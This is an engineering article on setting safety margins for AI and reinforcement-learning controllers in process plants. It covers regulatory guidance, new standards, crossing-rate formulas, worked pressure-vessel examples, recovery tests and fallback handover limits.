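In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The US National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote it. The guidance is voluntary.

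Its most important advice for risk analysts is that adding AI inevitably creates new failure states, which operators should include in their safety and incident response procedures. Those procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI system. For the gas vessel, operators could reasonably start with the failures listed earlier.

The agencies also recommend safe operating bounds that can reveal drift or a harmful change in the model, and thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. They give no values. For the vessel, the handover to ordinary loops at 7.8 bar suggested earlier would be one such threshold, and a disagreement of more than 0.2 bar between two pressure sensors could be another. This fallback would be a BPCS function, so it would have to meet the usual conditions before it could be given any credit.

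The guidance suggests that operators can move software thresholds from fixed settings to anomaly detection as their processes mature. This may help find subtle faults, but replacing an alarm or trip setting this way would be a mistake, particularly if the anomaly detector were itself learned.

The agencies say that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. They mention unreliability and hallucination, in which a model produces false but plausible information. Most learned controllers are not language models, but the warning covers other AI too. In Rosenthal's simulated distillation column, a language model proposed purity targets and a separate program decided whether each was safe. The warning does not clearly rule out that arrangement, but it would rule out letting the model overrule the program.

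The agencies want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. But a person cannot be the main protection against every failure. If the vessel's outlet is blocked while the feed valve is fully open, the pressure rises from the alarm limit to the trip setting in only 40 seconds.

The guidance also recommends continually refining models with new plant data, after testing them in simulation. This helps against drift, but each update weakens the evidence from past operation. A sensible compromise would be to monitor the controller continuously and update it only when monitoring shows a need.

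### New standards for AI and functional safety

The technical report reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards describes methods but does not set requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to set them in its first part, with guidance and examples in the other two. Belliardi listed all three parts as in progress in May 2026. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) page *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3* shows that the comment period on a draft of the examples had closed in April.

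DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's description of the first part, says the part will cover both AI inside safety functions and safety functions without AI that keep an AI system safe, such as a conventional trip around a learned controller. The second subject is likely to be more useful to process plants, since few have a reason to put a neural network inside the trip.

The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* reports that voting on the first part closed on 13 November 2026 and that its scope now addresses AI. The new edition would matter to an owner who wanted to claim SIL 1 for a learned controller, but it would not automatically apply to a controller that remained an ordinary part of the BPCS with no safety claim.

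IEC 61511 is being revised more slowly. *Jahresbericht 2025 TK 065* (2026), from the Swiss electrical engineering association Electrosuisse, says the committee planned to have a first draft of the next edition in August 2026. A first draft normally goes through several stages of comment and voting, so analysts will probably be using the 2016 edition, with its floor on BPCS failure rates, for some time.

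## How much margin a learned controller needs

The gas vessel's controller envelope ends at 7.5 bar, 0.7 bar below the alarm limit. Whether that margin is enough depends on how much the pressure fluctuates in normal operation, how closely the sensor readings agree, and how far the pressure rises if the learned controller fails and an ordinary control loop takes over.

### Existing rules on margins

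There appears to be no standard figure for the distance between a controller's envelope and the nearest alarm, and HSE's *Control systems* gives none. The closest prescribed figure is for relief valves. SAFTENG's *2010 Section VIII — Division 1 Nonmandatory Appendix M*, a reprint of advice in the American pressure vessel code, recommends at least 5 psi (0.35 bar) between the operating pressure and the valve's setting, for settings up to 70 psi. If plants ignore upsets and instrument delays when they choose the gap, the valve may become "in effect, a pressure controller", which it was not designed to be. The appendix describes a valve that opens at 100 psi and closes again at 93. A controller that held the pressure at 95 psi would be below the setting, but once the valve had opened, it would not close properly.

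Nuclear plants have a worked-out method for sizing a different margin, the gap between a trip setting and the limit it protects. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) accepts an allowance for each random source of error if it covers 95% of cases with 95% confidence. Engineers with too little data for that have to choose a bounding value and document their reasons. ISA's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018) reports that settings most often drifted out of compliance because they left too little margin for instrument accuracy, calibration and the environment. Some plants had put the setting exactly on the limit.

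None of this advice covers a controller's distance from the alarm, so the plant has to calculate it.

### The parts of the margin

The calculation works inward from the alarm limit, as the alarm calculation worked inward from the trip:

Highest target = alarm limit − normal variation − sensor disagreement − movement before detection − takeover overshoot

Normal variation is how much the pressure moves around its target when everything works. It depends on the controller as well as the process, so records from when operators or PID loops ran the plant are a poor guide. The new controller might remove slow swings and add fast ones.

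A learned controller can also settle slightly off its target. Durkin and colleagues found such lasting offsets when they trained policies on recorded data from a simulated polymer reactor. A PID loop normally removes an offset because the accumulated error keeps moving the valve until the error is gone. If a policy that moves the valve directly holds 10.1 bar when its target is 10.0, the highest allowed target must drop by another 0.1 bar.

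Sensor disagreement matters only if the controller and the alarm use different sensors, because an error in a shared sensor shifts both readings equally. If the alarm's sensor reads higher than the controller's, the alarm sounds before the controller's reading reaches the alarm limit. Two sensors that can each be wrong by 0.05 bar can disagree by 0.1 bar. Separate sensors are usually worth that small loss of operating range, for the reasons given earlier.

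The last two terms apply when the learned controller fails. The pressure keeps rising until the control system detects the failure, then rises further while the fallback controller brings it under control.

### How often a fluctuating pressure crosses a limit

No fixed margin guarantees that normal variation will never reach a limit, so engineers have to choose how often they will tolerate reaching it. Rice's formula, which the Bell Laboratories engineer Stephen Rice published in the 1940s, relates that frequency to the size of the margin.

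Consider a short interval Δt. A pressure rising at speed v crosses the limit u during that interval if it starts less than v × Δt below it. The probability is p(u) × v × Δt, where p(u) is the probability density of the pressure at the limit. Averaging over all speeds gives:

crossings per hour = p(u) × average upward speed (with falling speeds counted as zero)

If the pressure follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, its speed at any moment is independent of its value. The average upward speed is then the same at every limit, and only p(u) changes. It falls in proportion to exp(−k²/2), where k is the distance from the average pressure to the limit in standard deviations. Therefore:

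crossings = baseline rate × exp(−k²/2)

The baseline rate is how often the pressure rises through its own average, which an engineer can count on a trend chart. Rearranging the formula gives the distance for a tolerated number of crossings:

k = √(2 × ln(baseline rate / tolerated rate))

With six baseline crossings an hour and a standard deviation of 0.1 bar, the results are:

| Distance above the average | k | Average time between crossings |
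|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bar | 1 | 16 minutes |
| 0.2 bar | 2 | 74 minutes |
| 0.3 bar | 3 | 15 hours |
| 0.4 bar | 4 | 3 weeks |
| 0.5 bar | 5 | 5 years |
| 0.6 bar | 6 | 1,200 years |

On paper, the benefit of added margin is small for the first few tenths of a bar and large after that. The last row is not credible, for reasons given below.

### A worked example

Take a second vessel with a trip setting of 12.0 bar. The fastest rise that the alarm has to cover is 0.1 bar a minute, operators need ten minutes, and the measurement error is 0.1 bar. The alarm limit is then:

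12.0 − (0.1 × 10) − 0.1 = 10.9 bar

The pressure has a standard deviation of 0.1 bar and crosses its baseline six times an hour, or about 4,380 times a month. If one alarm a month from normal variation is acceptable, k = √(2 × ln 4,380) = 4.1, and the allowance for variation is 4.1 × 0.1 = 0.41 bar.

Suppose the control system needs one minute to establish that the learned controller has failed, during which the pressure rises by 0.1 bar. An ordinary pressure loop then takes two minutes to stop the rise, which adds another 0.1 bar. The takeover allowance is therefore 0.2 bar. The controller and the alarm share a sensor, so there is no allowance for disagreement:

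10.9 − 0.41 − 0.2 = 10.29, or about 10.3 bar

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Alarm limit (bar) | Variation (bar) | Takeover (bar) | Highest target (bar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10.9 | 0.41 | 0.2 | 10.3 |
| Twice as many baseline crossings | 10.9 | 0.43 | 0.2 | 10.3 |
| One alarm a year instead of one a month | 10.9 | 0.47 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| Standard deviation of 0.2 bar | 10.9 | 0.82 | 0.2 | 9.9 |
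| Operators need 15 minutes | 10.4 | 0.41 | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| Fastest rise of 0.2 bar a minute | 9.9 | 0.41 | 0.6 | 8.9 |

The tolerated alarm rate has little effect on the margin. Cutting it from one alarm a month to one a year adds only 0.06 bar. The standard deviation matters much more. If it doubled and the target stayed the same, the pressure would exceed the 0.41 bar allowance about every 80 minutes instead of once a month.

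Doubling the rate of rise adds the most to the required margin because it affects the calculation in three places: it moves the alarm inward by 1.0 bar, doubles the movement before detection, and quadruples the overshoot. The overshoot grows with the square of the rate because a rise that is twice as fast also takes the fallback loop twice as long to stop.

The gas vessel's 0.7 bar margin looks reasonable by this method. Its slow fault also raises the pressure by 0.1 bar a minute, so the same takeover allowance leaves 0.5 bar for variation. With the same baseline rate, 0.5 bar is enough if the standard deviation is at most 0.12 bar.

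### Limits on targets and limits on measurements

The 10.3 bar limit applies to the target. When the target is at this limit, the measured pressure will be above 10.3 bar about half the time, which is acceptable. The control system also needs a limit on the measured pressure, at which it takes over from the learned controller. In the example, this handover limit is 10.7 bar, the alarm limit minus the takeover allowance.

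Confusing the handover limit with the clamp on the target causes problems. If engineers set the handover limit at 10.3 bar, normal variation reaches it six times an hour and the learned controller is rarely in control. If they clamp the target at 10.7 bar, the pressure passes the handover limit six times an hour, and it may already be well above that limit when an actual failure begins.

A controller that moves valves directly, like the one on the butadiene column, may have no pressure target to clamp. Engineers can still limit the measured pressure and its average over, say, an hour. An hourly average above 10.3 bar would show that the policy was running too close to the alarm, even if the pressure had not yet reached 10.7 bar.

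### The recovery test

The takeover allowance assumes that the fallback controller can return the process to normal before it reaches the trip. To pass the recovery test, the fallback controller must be able to do this from every state inside the envelope.

A state includes the pressure, how fast it is changing, the valve positions, and how much heat or material the equipment contains. The fallback loop in the example can reduce the rate of pressure rise by 0.05 bar per minute every minute. The next table shows what happens if the learned controller fails as the pressure passes 10.7 bar at different rates.

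| Speed at 10.7 bar (bar a minute) | Rise before detection (bar) | Overshoot (bar) | Peak (bar) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10.9 | Just reaches the alarm limit |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 11.3 | Alarm, but no trip |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 11.9 | Trip if its sensor reads 0.1 bar high |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 12.7 | Trip |

All four states have the same pressure, so a limit on pressure alone would allow either all four or none. A learned controller could produce the faster rises by moving several targets together, as in the previous section's heater example. The envelope also needs a limit on how fast the pressure rises. In this example, a limit of 0.2 bar a minute would pass the recovery test at 10.7 bar.

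To run the test, engineers start a simulator in each state, make the learned controller fail in the worst way they can think of, and switch to the fallback after the detection time. With more than a few variables, they cannot try every combination, so they can have an optimizer search for the starting state with the highest peak. If the search finds no starting state that leads to a trip, that is encouraging but does not prove that none exists.

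A fallback PID loop continues to accumulate error while the learned controller operates the valve, so it may first move the valve the wrong way when it takes over. Engineers normally prevent this by making the standby loop track the actual valve position. They should also try a few deliberate handovers on the real plant, at a pressure well below the limits, and compare the overshoot with the simulator's. HSE expects control systems to be stable in upsets, start-up and shutdown as well as in normal operation, and a fallback should meet the same standard.

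Some plants have no automatic fallback. If an operator needed five minutes to take over the second vessel by hand, the pressure would rise by 0.5 bar in that time, and the highest target would drop below 10 bar.

### Control invariant sets

Control theory formalizes the idea behind the recovery test as a control invariant set, a set in which every state has at least one permitted action that keeps the next state in the set. The process can therefore stay in the set indefinitely. The recovery test is stricter in one respect, because a particular fallback controller must find the right action, while an invariant set only guarantees that one exists.

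*Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (Bo, Agyeman and colleagues, 2023) calculates the largest such set for a simulated reactor. The reaction gives off heat, and the controller has to keep the reactor between 345 and 355 K by setting the coolant temperature between 285 and 315 K. The set covers the reactor's whole permitted temperature range but only part of the permitted range of reactant concentration. At a concentration outside the set, the reactor would eventually break its limits however the controller set the coolant temperature, even if the reactor's temperature and concentration were both still within limits. Separate clamps on temperature and concentration would not detect this.

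The team used the set to train policies. Each training run started inside the set, the scoring penalized leaving it, and the simulator returned the reactor to its previous state after each exit. After 10,000 training episodes, the policies left the set in 8.42% of test episodes on average. Policies trained with only the ordinary temperature and concentration limits failed in 34.30% of test episodes, and still failed in 14.58% after five times as much training.

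A controller with an 8% failure rate would be useless in a plant, so Bo and colleagues added a safety supervisor that uses a model to predict the next state before each action. If the prediction is outside the set, the supervisor immediately retrains the policy and, if that does not work in time, takes a safe action from a stored table. With the supervisor, the reactor never left the set in 10,000 episodes.

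They then added disturbances of up to 0.1 mol/L in the feed's concentration and 2 K in its temperature, and calculated a smaller set that allowed for them. A supervisor that checked each action against the worst possible disturbance again had no failures. One that ignored the disturbances in its predictions failed in 28 of the 10,000 episodes. Each worst-case check took about 0.2 seconds, well within the six seconds between actions.

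These results are strong evidence that checking recoverability before each action works when the model is right. They are weaker evidence for a plant whose model is wrong, because the simulated disturbances came from exactly the range the supervisor assumed. The 10,000 episodes also amount to only about 139 days of operation, so most of the confidence has to come from the mathematical proof, which needs the same assumptions. Retraining in service would be hard to reconcile with change control. A plant could instead freeze the policy and use only the table of safe actions, which the method permits with some loss of performance.

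A real reactor may also have no online sensor for concentration, the variable that mattered most here. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes methods for inferring unmeasured states, typically as probability distributions. The recovery test should then use every plausible concentration, since the most likely one may be inside the set when the true one is not.

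### Finding the margin by simulation

Invariant sets are hard to calculate for large processes. Constraint back-off is simpler. Engineers move the controller's limit inward by some distance, called the back-off, and adjust that distance until simulated violations are rare enough. The variation allowance in the pressure example is a back-off calculated from a formula.

Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, combined back-offs with Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action. For each limit, they trained an additional network to predict the worst violation that would follow an action at any later time in the batch. They compare this to driving toward a wall, where the driver has to brake long before reaching it. Among the actions whose predicted worst violation plus the back-off is within the limit,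 the controller picks the one with the highest estimated reward. The researchers then simulated many batches with random variations and used a root-finding method to adjust the back-offs until the share of batches with a violation matched a chosen value.

The team tested the method on two simulated batch processes. One grows microorganisms that make a blue pigment, with limits on nitrate and on the ratio of product to biomass. The other is a chemical reactor whose temperature must stay below 420 K and whose volume must stay below 800 litres.

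| Process | Violations without back-off | Violations with back-off | Product without back-off | Product with back-off | Loss of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment | 82% of batches | 1% | 0.169 | 0.166 | 2% |
| Chemical reactor | 44% of batches | 9% | 680 | 532 | 22% |

In the pigment process, a very small sacrifice removed nearly all the violations. The reactor, by contrast, lost more than a fifth of its product and still broke a limit in 9% of batches, close to the 10% the team had allowed. At two batches a day, that would be more than one violation a week, which might be tolerable for a limit well inside the alarm but not for a safe operating limit.

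Pan and colleagues also report that model predictive control violated limits in 53% and 66% of batches, and present this as an advantage of their method. The results are better evidence for back-offs than for learned controllers, because the predictive controller had no back-off, and their own controller without back-offs did worse than the predictive controller in the pigment process.

Unlike Rice's formula, the simulation method does not need a Gaussian signal, but it needs many runs to estimate the rate of rare events. The team used 400 test runs. A 1% violation rate in that sample is about four violations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.5%. To support a rate of 1 in 10,000, engineers would need 30,000 runs without a violation.

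### Disturbances that are not Gaussian

In real plants, pumps stop, valves stick and storms cool the equipment within minutes. Large disturbances are therefore more common than a bell curve predicts, so Rice's formula can be badly wrong at the distances where engineers want to use it.

Suppose the pressure in the second vessel has a standard deviation of 0.1 bar 99% of the time, but 0.3 bar for about seven hours a month, when an upstream unit changes its feed. The overall standard deviation is 0.104 bar, so an engineer who looked only at that number would barely notice the larger swings. With a 0.41 bar allowance, the formula predicts about two crossings a month, but there are actually about 18, and 17 of them happen in those seven hours.

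The allowance can also be too large. If a policy makes the pressure swing in a sine wave with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar, the pressure never moves more than about 0.14 bar from its average, so an allowance of 0.41 bar is excessive.

The objection is right, but the formula is still useful because engineers can check it against crossings at smaller distances, which happen often enough to count. At 0.3 bar above the average, the formula predicts 49 crossings a month for the second vessel. The seven rough hours would bring the count to about 75, a clear warning that the distribution has a heavy tail. The plant could then lower the target before each feed change and keep the higher target for the other 99% of the time.

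The trip and the time allowed for the operator to respond cover faults such as a blocked outlet, whatever the shape of the distribution, so the variation term should not include them.

### Adding up allowances

Every engineer who contributes to the calculation may add a little extra, and each allowance assumes the worst case. In the example, the target of 10.3 bar is six standard deviations from the alarm, although the plant required only 4.1. Adding the allowances together assumes that the learned controller fails just as the pressure reaches its highest point of the month.

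How much of this is waste depends on how the control system detects a failure. If it relies on the pressure passing 10.7 bar, normal variation has to stay below that value and the allowances have to be added together. If it instead compares the controller's commands with a simple model and can detect a failure within a minute at any pressure, the handover limit is unnecessary. The target can then rise by 0.2 bar to about 10.5 bar, provided the detection is reliable. Normal variation still reaches the alarm only once a month. If a failure begins when the pressure is two standard deviations above the target, which is unusual, the peak is 10.69 + 0.2 = 10.89 bar, still below the alarm.

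The nuclear method offers a general rule for combining errors. The NRC allows engineers to combine random, independent errors statistically, typically by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Errors that are dependent or not random may simply add. The NRC and the industry have argued about which method to use for sensors that run for 24 months between calibrations and have a quoted drift of 0.25% per six months. Simple addition gives 1.0% and the square-root method gives 0.5%, a difference of 0.08 bar on a sensor with a range of 16 bar. A sensor that drifts steadily in one direction needs the 1.0% allowance, because the 0.5% figure is right only if the drift in each period is independent of the last.

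For the learned controller, movement before detection and takeover overshoot should add, because the same fast rise makes both of them large.

### The value of running near a constraint

Optimizers often raise profit by running a process close to a limit, so any margin reduces their benefit. In the reactor that Bo and colleagues simulated, the most profitable steady temperature was 354.98 K, only 0.02 K below the limit. The learned controllers settled far from the limit. This was sensible because disturbances could change the feed temperature by 2 K, but the controllers may have kept more margin than they needed.

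One comparison in the study suggests that the training, rather than the margin, limited profit. A policy trained with an extra penalty for leaving the range 348–352 K earned about 1% more on average than one trained for profit without that penalty. A tighter limit cannot raise the best achievable profit, so the less restricted policy had evidently not found its best strategy.

In the second vessel, the target is 1.7 bar below the trip. The ten minutes allowed for the operator to respond account for 1.0 bar, normal variation for 0.4, the takeover for 0.2 and measurement error for 0.1. Halving the standard deviation of the normal variation would let the target rise by 0.2 bar. Cutting the operator's response time from ten minutes to five, perhaps with a remotely operated valve, would let it rise by 0.5 bar. Owners who want more profit from a learned controller may therefore do better by improving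 the response to alarms than by retraining the policy.

These figures apply when the alarm is the lowest limit. If the upper limit of an integrity operating window is below the alarm, engineers should start from the window's limit instead and also count the time spent near it, as described earlier.

### When to recalculate

A margin applies only to the particular controller and plant it was set for. Bo and colleagues trained 20 policies with the same settings, and the best left the invariant set in 0.02% of test episodes while the worst did so in 13.90%. A retrained policy can therefore behave quite differently from the one it replaces, even when the training method is the same.

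| Change | What to recalculate |
|---|---|
| Retraining or any other policy update | Variation, offset, fastest rise, recovery test |
| New feed or a different production rate | Variation, fastest rise, recovery test |
| New alarm limit or trip setting | Every limit inside it |
| New valve, sensor or signal filter | Fastest rise, sensor disagreement, detection time, recovery test |
| Retuned fallback loop | Takeover overshoot, recovery test |

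The controller's limits should tighten as soon as someone tightens an alarm limit, but if someone loosens the alarm limit, the controller's limits should stay unchanged until a review confirms that the process can use the wider range.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends that nuclear plants review their operating limits after every modification, and periodically even without one because equipment ages. It also recommends that temporary changes get at least the same assessment and approval as permanent ones. Both rules suit learned controllers, whose owners may be tempted to widen an envelope for a trial. *Writing in the Margins* (2021), a conference paper on safe operating limits, emphasizes the danger of normalizing deviance, in which people gradually accept operation outside the limits as normal.

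After an update, the plant has no record of how much the pressure varies under the new policy. Eight hours of operation contain only about 48 swings. If they gave a standard deviation of 0.10 bar and each swing counted as an independent sample, the true value could be up to 0.12 bar at 95% confidence. A cautious owner could start as though the standard deviation had doubled, which in the example means a highest target of 9.9 bar. The owner could then raise the target after a month of normal results, although a month in summer would reveal little about the winter.

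Software can recalculate the standard deviation every week and compare it with the value used in the margin calculation. If the standard deviation in the second vessel rose from 0.10 to 0.12 bar, the pressure would reach the handover limit about 13 times a month instead of once. The plant should then lower the highest target to 10.2 bar and find out what caused the increase.
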